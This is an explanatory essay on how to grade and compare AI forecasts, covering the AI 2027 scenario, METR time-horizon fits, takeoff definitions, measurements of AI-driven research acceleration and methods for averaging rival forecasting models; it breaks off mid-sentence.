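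R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, got the lowest grade, a pace of 17%. The blog Second Thoughts took this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the grade mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. For example, if they had expected the speedup from AI to rise from 10% to 20% and now thought it had risen from 2% to 12%, it would have grown by the full ten points. But measured from the original 10%, it would have risen only two points, for a grade of 20%. A low pace can therefore mean either that progress was slow or that the forecasters misjudged where it began, and these have different implications for the next few years.

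In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takes 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which is the end of 2027, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it puts automated coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase came from dropping old predictions rather than from faster progress. The dropped predictions included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where AI had fallen well short. The update also found new misses, such as no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

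### Why a pace is not a score

These percentages don't measure how good a probability forecast was. Suppose one person published the scenario as a warning and gave AI a 5% chance of keeping up with it, while another person gave AI a 90% chance. The pace is 65% for both, although the second forecast was much worse. No scoring rule applies, because a scenario is a single path with no probability attached.

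Measuring pace also doesn't show whether a rival forecast would have done better. If someone had written a scenario that ran at half the speed of *AI 2027*, reality would have moved at 1.3 times that scenario's pace, which is a closer match. To compare models by pace, forecasters would need to say beforehand how likely different paces were. If one model gave a 40% chance to a pace between 50% and 80%, and another gave that range 10%, a result of 65% would favour the first by 4 to 1.

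Kokotajlo also uses the grading to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI automates coding in mid-2027. Three other methods gave him similar dates, which he takes as some reason for more confidence. The agreement would be a stronger reason if the methods were independent, but he chose the main parameters for all three himself. In a footnote, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

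### Two good fits, seventeen months apart

A close fit to the record doesn't make a model a better guide than a rival that fits equally well. METR's time horizons are an example. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR also fitted a doubling time of 89 days using models since 2024, and one of 196 days using the whole series since 2019.

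Suppose a reader wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 10,020 minutes, or 31 times as long as 320 minutes, so it takes just under five doublings:

4.97 × 89 days ≈ 442 days, or February 2027,

4.97 × 196 days ≈ 974 days, or July 2028.

Both are fits to the same series, and they differ by 17 months. The choice between them depends on whether whatever changed around 2024 will last, which favors the shorter doubling time, or was a temporary burst, which favors the longer one. How well each line fits past measurements can't settle this, because the dispute is over which measurements are relevant.

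Errors in the measurements matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's true figure was 256 minutes, the two dates move back by only one and two months. (Lower recent values would also lengthen the 89-day doubling time somewhat.)

A new measurement favours the faster line. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The faster line reaches 16 hours in April 2026, and the slower line reaches it in about October. However, Mythos may have been unusually good for its date, and the AI Futures Project treats it as above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models.

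METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In February 2027 the faster line will be at 167 hours and the slower one at about 25, so both will be out of range. METR will need longer tasks to tell the two lines apart.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

titotal, who works as a computational physicist, had made a similar point in June 2025 about the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. That model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. titotal drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's 11 measurements at the time. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, and one curve never reached it. In another comparison, two curves with three adjustable numbers each were almost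 indistinguishable on past data. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleagues agreed with titotal about the curves and said that the section would have suited their own blog. But they disagreed with titotal's conclusion that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data. Lifland replied that people can't avoid such decisions, since anyone choosing whether to spend years at law school is relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

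Their main technical dispute was about one type of curve, to which the model gave 45% of the weight. On this curve each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, an unlimited number of doublings takes

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The horizon is therefore infinite after 50 months, and the starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon just as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

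Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On their view, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the curve is extended back that far, the first doubling takes about 18 years and the infinite horizon is about 180 years away. Their reply deals with the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that the 10% is right. The date is sensitive to that figure. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, the 50 months would become 62.5.

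They also defended the general shape. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI can get there with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument seems sound, but that point could come next year or long after 2030. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks or months, and he found that his published curve accelerated too early to match that guess.

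titotal's most damaging criticism came from running the model backwards. The model includes a factor for how much AI speeds up AI research, about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the published code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. The same distance into the past, it gave about 0.4, which would mean that AI tools had once made research less than half as fast as having no tools at all.

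This was a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the part of the factor above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1 in the past. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. Together with other corrections, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median of the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid both critics $500.

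The corrected model matches the past better on the disputed curve but worse on the ordinary exponential one. Lifland and his colleagues admit that the improvement was luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. By their own account, nobody did so until a critic got involved. They are right that a 30% chance is still worth preparing for, but this check takes an afternoon and would have revealed an error large enough to change the headline.

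### Running an honest backtest

titotal's check was a backcast, which runs a finished model backwards from the present. It can expose bugs, but the modellers chose their numbers with the whole series in front of them, so a good match proves little. A backtest is stricter. The tester gives the model only the data up to a past date and compares its output with what followed.

METR's time-horizon series allows a small check. In April 2025, the documentation for the *AI 2027* model cited two doubling times from METR's first results: seven months for the series since 2019, and three and a half months for 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. From that starting point, the slower rate implied a horizon of 146 minutes nine months later, when Opus 4.5 came out, and the faster rate implied 357. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is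 closer to the faster rate's figure, and would be even if the March correction lowered the measurement by the full 20%.

Using the 89-day and 196-day doubling times would have made this test unfair, because METR calculated them from data that included Opus 4.5. Even without them, the test is imperfect because both horizons come from the task set METR introduced in January 2026, which forecasters didn't have in 2025. It is also a single comparison, and a proper test would repeat it from many starting dates.

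A short backtest also can't settle the dispute over the shape of the curve. Starting from 60 minutes, with the first doubling taking five months, steady exponential growth gives 209 minutes after nine months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the figure is 221 minutes. The difference is about 6%, far smaller than METR's March correction. After 50 months, the first curve is at about 1,000 hours and the second is infinite.

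The hardest part of any backtest is keeping out what the tester already knows. Someone who builds a model in 2026 and tests it on data up to 2020 knows that language models succeeded, and is unlikely to choose equations in which they fail. It helps to write down beforehand which data count, which inputs come from judgement, and which simple alternative, such as a steady doubling, the model has to beat. Other people can also supply the judgements without seeing what they imply. Lifland's team collected six estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research before checking how well the model, with its corrected formula, reproduced them.

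Modellers sometimes have good reason to exclude data or give it less weight. Lifland and his colleagues give less weight to METR's earliest models because METR measured them on a different kind of task. But a modeller who does this after seeing that the points fit badly can justify almost any curve, so modellers should choose how to weight the data before fitting the curve.

One sign that someone has tuned a model to the past is a large number of adjustable parts for the amount of data. titotal counted at least six in a simplified version of the *AI 2027* model, for 11 measurements. Another sign is that each new version fits history well while forecasts from earlier versions keep missing. A third is an input chosen because it makes the model match the past. Lifland's team later set the acceleration at 8% per doubling instead of 10%, and rejected 30% partly because it matched the past badly.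 Choosing an input this way is sensible, but the past is then no longer an independent test of it.

Forecasts already on record avoid the problem. *AI 2027* and its model forecast that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and that AI will succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Company accounts will show the revenue, and investors will set the valuation. The forecast about coding tasks bears most directly on when AI will automate coding, but such tasks are far longer than METR can now measure reliably.

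## Comparing predictions about the speed of takeoff

Forecasts of takeoff are harder to compare than a forecast of whether the leading AI company's revenue will reach $55 billion, which anyone will be able to check in January 2027. Takeoff is a path instead of a single event, so two forecasters who both expect it to last two years may be timing different parts of it. Each starts timing at the level of AI ability they think matters most, so their forecasts are conditional on different thresholds, and nobody can start timing until AI reaches them.

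Forecasts of fast and slow takeoff can also agree until late in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project agreed in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their model has no discontinuities, and they compared its curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A gradual increase in automation therefore favours neither side, which helps explain why the two groups found no strong disagreements about the next few years.

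### What counts as fast

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would require growth averaging about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% now. The test uses only economic data, so it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI. However, many more years of 3% growth would be compatible with either result, so we may not know the result until takeoff is nearly over.

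The AI Futures Project instead measures the time between milestones in what AI can do, such as automated coding and superintelligence. That gap was about a year in *AI 2027* and two years in the group's later estimates, so its expected takeoff became longer as well as later. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median is 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. If AI reaches his 20% mark two years before it automates coding, a four-year takeoff by his definition could be the same as a two-year takeoff by the AI Futures Project's.

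Forecasters can use R&D uplift without waiting for a milestone, but they have to say what AI speeds up. An engineer might write code eight times as fast with AI and still wait just as long for her experiments to finish. Her coding uplift would be 8, while the uplift in AI progress might be less than 2.

The table shows two imaginary paths on which these measures give different results. On path A, AI quickly becomes superhuman, but factories and power stations take years to build. On path B, AI improves slowly and governments restrict its use until 2041.

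| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| AI reaches superintelligence | December 2028 | January 2040 |
| Growth in world output | Doubles from 2029 to 2033, then doubles during 2036 | 3% a year to 2040, then doubles during 2041 |
| Time between milestones | 11 months (fast) | 12 years (slow) |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast |

Something like path A may be realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where computers can check results with little compute, without improving as quickly at the broad abilities.

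"Recursive self-improvement" has a similar problem. According to a METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun, if one uses the first definition and the other requires full autonomy.

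### The feedback model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the hypothesis that AI able to run the whole development cycle would quickly build better AI, which would build still better AI. Sceptics often reply that hardware would limit this process. A simple model shows what could happen even with a fixed amount of hardware.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose also that AI does the research, so research effort is proportional to software efficiency. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

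1. To double software efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. Software is twice as efficient as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the research goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. With r = 1.2, the second takes about 3.6 months and the fifth takes about 2.5. With r = 0.8, the second takes 4.8 months and the fifth takes 8. The next table gives software efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

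| Months since the start | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| 24 | about 590 | about 21 |

The two paths differ by only about a fifth after eight months but are very different after two years. Even after one year, the gap would be hard to detect because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that all algorithmic improvements together raise efficiency 3.5-fold a year and another that they raise it tenfold. So a forecaster who believes r = 1.2 and one who believes r = 0.8 could both claim that the first year went as expected.

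In the same model, the reported length of a takeoff depends heavily on when timing starts. With r = 1.2, the first six doublings take about 18 months and the next six take about nine. A forecaster who times all twelve doublings will report a takeoff of about 27 months, while one who starts at a threshold after the sixth will report about nine.

The model can't be right indefinitely. With r = 1.2, an unlimited number of doublings takes only 37 months, much as in the curve that titotal criticised. By the 37th doubling, AI would have to double its efficiency in about two days, which leaves little time to train a successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise growth may still be faster than exponential but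 never becomes infinite.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how a fixed delay affects the speed of self-improvement. He defines a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is 1.2, a small extra gain in ability grows by at most 20% per development cycle, however much research a company does. With six-month cycles, the gain would take nearly two years to double. Forecasters who agree that the feedback loop amplifies itself could still disagree about whether takeoff lasts months or many years.

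### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and estimate each link of the loop separately. They say acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Roughly, this requires

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

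They estimate r by comparing growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, so r is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest 6.5 for the last link. The middle link must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

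To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers had been hard to distinguish from zero, and Claude's ECI score had since risen by 16 points. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even this generous estimate leaves the loop too weak to sustain itself. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and according to the METR note, they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

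The value of r strongly affects the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of algorithmic progress, and repeating their calculation with each estimate gives the following results.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

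The estimates cover different parts of the training process, so they aren't fully interchangeable. Still, at the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. An error in the growth of research inputs matters just as much. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than the value in the table.

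Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The 9% and 15% above imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Much of that difference could come from how far one trusts the survey of Anthropic's staff. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. If the same were true of Anthropic's researchers, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

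Fast progress doesn't show that the loop is strong either. Burtsev points out that heavy spending can produce rapid growth without any self-amplification, and that self-amplification may look like ordinary acceleration when it has just begun. Studying one company may also miss the loop. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

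### What the companies report about themselves

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) estimated the uplift this would give research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and code output rose eightfold, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps most with unimportant code, and could be lower still if AI simply writes longer programs.

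In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the tasks in the company's data, but completed none autonomously. People who expect a fast takeoff can cite the rise over six months, while Naam can cite the lack of autonomously completed tasks. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, had already dismissed the company's earlier evidence in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, writing that it showed only faster coding under human control.

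OpenAI's figures look less impressive, so exaggeration is less of a worry. Naam reports that OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80% success rate, their time horizon was about 15 minutes. *AI 2027* had implied about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times as long. Naam admits that these aren't the same kind of task, so the factor of 44 doesn't measure how far behind schedule AI is.

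His better evidence is that the horizon in July was about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. A difference in difficulty between OpenAI's tasks and METR's can't explain a flat trend within OpenAI's own data. But researchers might give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some improvement. OpenAI could check for this by giving each new model the same fixed set of tasks.

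*2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has since changed its rating too, classifying a newer Astra model as "High" for AI self-improvement. A company's rating of its own model against a threshold it chose is weak evidence about takeoff unless the company also publishes the measurements behind the rating.

### What outsiders have measured

Epoch AI works mostly from public data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), its researchers fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the researchers attribute this to reasoning models, and a new kind of model can speed up progress once without creating a feedback loop.

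Epoch's more recent scores don't show a further jump. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 in Epoch's trend since September 2024. In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview marked a break from the post-2024 trend, but one unusually strong model could be a one-off.

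In November, METR published the first detailed outside study of this question inside an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which included scores for unreleased models, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said that, given other sources of error, a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

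Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company had put the speedup at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, and that a different company document had given about 1.7. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate before or after, though that reading is still possible from Anthropic's public models alone.

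METR also estimated the acceleration using models from all developers, and got a factor of only 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would favour the sceptics. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), depending on the method.

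Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been roughly 1.2 times the old rate. Staff believed AI had a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be true if much of the extra work contributes little to better models. But in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, among other things.

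METR reached its own conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

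TheZvi interprets METR's findings as putting AI several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and says that a naive extrapolation gives full recursive self-improvement in under a year. He also stresses that METR found no clear bottlenecks, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. In contrast, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it requires more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would keep r low.

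A doubling in pace is compatible with both readings. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" by improving only one part of the training process. Suppose two parts each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power that one of them needs. Efficiency doubles, then progress stalls until somebody improves the other part. During the first year, this could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

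### Questions that could separate the two sides

The two sides could forecast what METR would find if it repeated its study in October 2027. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff gives a 60% chance that Anthropic's progress will be at least three times as fast as before October 2025, and a sceptic gives 10%. A result of three or more would favour the first forecaster by 6 to 1, and a lower result would favour the sceptic by 90 / 40 = 2.25 to 1. They would have to fix the index and the set of models beforehand, since the result this time was either 1.9 or 1.4 depending on that choice. They should also cancel the question if Anthropic deliberately slows down, as its chief executive has urged the whole industry to do, because the result would then not measure the strength of the loop.

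Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability raises research productivity, which would test the loop more directly. Anthropic could, for instance, give half its research teams its latest model and the other half a model that scores five ECI points lower. If each point raises productivity by 15%, the first group should be about twice as productive. If Naam is right about the overall shortfall, and it lies entirely in this link, each point raises productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, and the first group's advantage should be between 8% and 16%. A research team's productivity is hard to measure, but even a rough measure should show the difference between a 16% and a 100% advantage, and the experiment could finish long before takeoff does.

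## Combining forecasts or reporting a range when evidence cannot decide

A government planning for 2035 can't wait for every useful experiment. Suppose a fast model gives advanced AI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, a slow model gives it 10%, and tests so far haven't shown which is more accurate. The government can adopt one model, average the two forecasts, or keep both and plan for the range between them.

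Adopting one model makes sense once the evidence strongly favours it, except when forecasting rare events. If the government started with equal weights and the evidence then favoured the fast model by 20 to 1, the weighted average would be 67%, and using 70% instead would do little harm. But if the favoured model gave a catastrophe a 0.01% chance and the other gave it 10%, the average at 20 to 1 would still be about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the favoured model's figure.

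### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 70% and 10% is 40%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, with which Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts:

√(0.7 / 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.9) = 0.509, and 0.509 / 1.509 ≈ 34%.

Evidence changes either average by changing the weights. One bit of evidence for the fast model, a likelihood ratio of 2, moves equal weights to 2:1. The arithmetic mean then becomes 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 10% = 50%.

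*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for someone who thinks that one of several models is roughly right but doesn't know which. It also shows that the geometric mean of odds can break the addition rule. For example, three forecasters might divide the future into arrival by 2035, arrival from 2036 to 2050, and anything later, with each giving 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds then gives 32.5% for every period, which adds up to 97.4%, although one of the three must happen. Scaling the figures up to 100% fixes the total, but it raises arrival by 2035 from 32.5% to 33.3% only because the forecasters gave separate probabilities for the two later periods.

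Commenters on the essay gave cases that favour the geometric mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter simulated forecasters who had each followed the same developing story up to a different random moment. Those who had seen more of it tended to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean did better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. He added that the geometric mean also has the better record on Metaculus for single yes-or-no questions.

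Both averages fail when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns something different that lowers her forecast to 25%. Each discovery counts 3 to 1 against the event, so together they count 9 to 1 against it, and the combined forecast should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined forecast should be 50%. Most AI forecasters rely on the same public data, so this probably matters less for them than for two doctors who have run different tests.

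The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for the government's two models, because they rest on rival assumptions and the government is unsure which hold. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasts from people who have already taken everything they know into account.

### What the weights mean

Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. It updates the starting weights using likelihood ratios.

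*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which none of the candidate models is correct. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates are curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the closest candidate, the curve centred on 3, even though a mixture of candidates predicts better.

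Stacking finds such a mixture by choosing the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on past outcomes, with each outcome left out of the data used to predict it. The table shows a hypothetical record of 20 questions.

| Probability given to what happened | On 12 questions | On the other 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 80% | 40% |
| Slow model | 40% | 80% |

The likelihood ratio is 2¹² / 2⁸ = 16 in favour of the fast model, so Bayesian averaging moves it from 50% to 94%. Stacking looks for the weight w on the fast model that maximises the total logarithmic score,

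12 × log(0.4 + 0.4w) + 8 × log(0.8 − 0.4w),

and the answer is w = 80%. With 200 questions in the same proportions, the likelihood ratio would pass a trillion to one and Bayesian averaging would ignore the slow model altogether. Stacking would still give it 20%, because it does better on two questions in five. The mixture has an average penalty of 0.708 bits per question, slightly better than the fast model's 0.722.

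The 80% is the fast model's share in the mixture that would have performed best, not the probability that the model is true, so even someone who is sure that both models are false can use it.

Stacking also handles duplicate models better than Bayesian averaging does. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the curve centred on 4 to their list, Bayesian averaging gave that curve more weight and predicted worse, while stacking hardly changed. AI forecasters could easily give duplicates too much weight in the same way. If three groups publish nearly identical extrapolations of METR's time horizons, each giving 70%, and one historian gives 10%, equal weights produce an average of 55%, even though there are only two distinct views.

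However, Yao and colleagues found that stacking is unstable with very little data. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, given enough data, stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice when a true model exists but isn't among the models being combined. The proof doesn't cover problems where nobody can specify the true model, and forecasting AGI is presumably one of those. Weights learned from benchmark questions may also be wrong for AGI forecasts.

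### How Epoch AI weighted timeline models

When there are no outcomes to learn from, the weights have to come from judgement. For a 2023 review, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each of five timeline models was to be essentially accurate, scaled the answers to add up to 1, and averaged them.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Chance by 2050 |
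|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power of brains and evolution | 50% | 14%, 83% | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of AI research without success | 28% | 8%, 50% | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Gaps between past economic revolutions | 16% | 4%, 29% | 8% |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 3% | 0%, 15% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a brain | 3% | 0%, 7% | 25% |

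Epoch AI took an arithmetic mean of the models' forecasts because each model starts from different assumptions, and got a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089. For five forecasts by people and groups, it took the geometric mean of the odds and got 57% by 2050 and a median of 2045. It gave the most weight in this second group to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. Epoch AI didn't merge the two results. Merging them could have counted some evidence twice, since the people may have used the models in their own forecasts.

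The average hides a lot of disagreement among the eight. Applying one staff member's weights to the figures in the table gives a 41% chance by 2050, and applying another's gives 16%. Epoch AI warned that its aggregates were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging. For 2050, the weights seem to matter more. With the average weights, the arithmetic mean of the table's figures is 29% and the geometric mean of the odds is 24%. (Epoch AI's own 27% differs slightly because it first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast.)

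Epoch AI also cautioned that the forecasts concern somewhat different events, that the fitted curves involve judgement, and that the weights are a rough guide to which models its staff trusted, not exact credences or the team's own timelines. Scaling the weights to sum to 100% also leaves no probability that all the models are inaccurate. If a staff member gave each of the five models a 10% chance of being accurate, and no two could be accurate together, there would be a 50% chance that none was. Scaling would raise each 10% to 20% and reduce that 50% to zero.

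### Leaving room for models nobody has built

The obvious remedy is to add an entry for "none of these", but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) illustrates this with a model of AI catastrophe that lists four ways humanity might survive. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Adding "some other way", also with a 50% chance of failing, halves this to about 3.1%. If "some other way" covered four possibilities, each as likely to fail as the rest, the probability would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Unknown ways of surviving might also affect whether the known ones work. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the catastrophe a number or even a range, only a probability conditional on what we assume about the unknown possibilities.

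With timelines, how much the extra entry widens the range depends on its weight. If the government gives 20% to "neither model" and splits the rest equally between the two models, they contribute 0.8 × 40% (their average forecast) = 32%. The unknown model could give anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 32% and 52%. Grossi could fairly object that the 20% is itself a guess, but any weight from 10% to 30% would keep the total between 28% and 58%, which excludes both of the original forecasts.

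### When the starting weights decide the answer

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the strongest case against reporting a single number. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable people with different scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. An event can be unprecedented in human history and still have a canonical probability. Astronomers can track an asteroid, and each new observation of its orbit brings their estimates of an impact closer together. The essay argues that an AI catastrophe is different:

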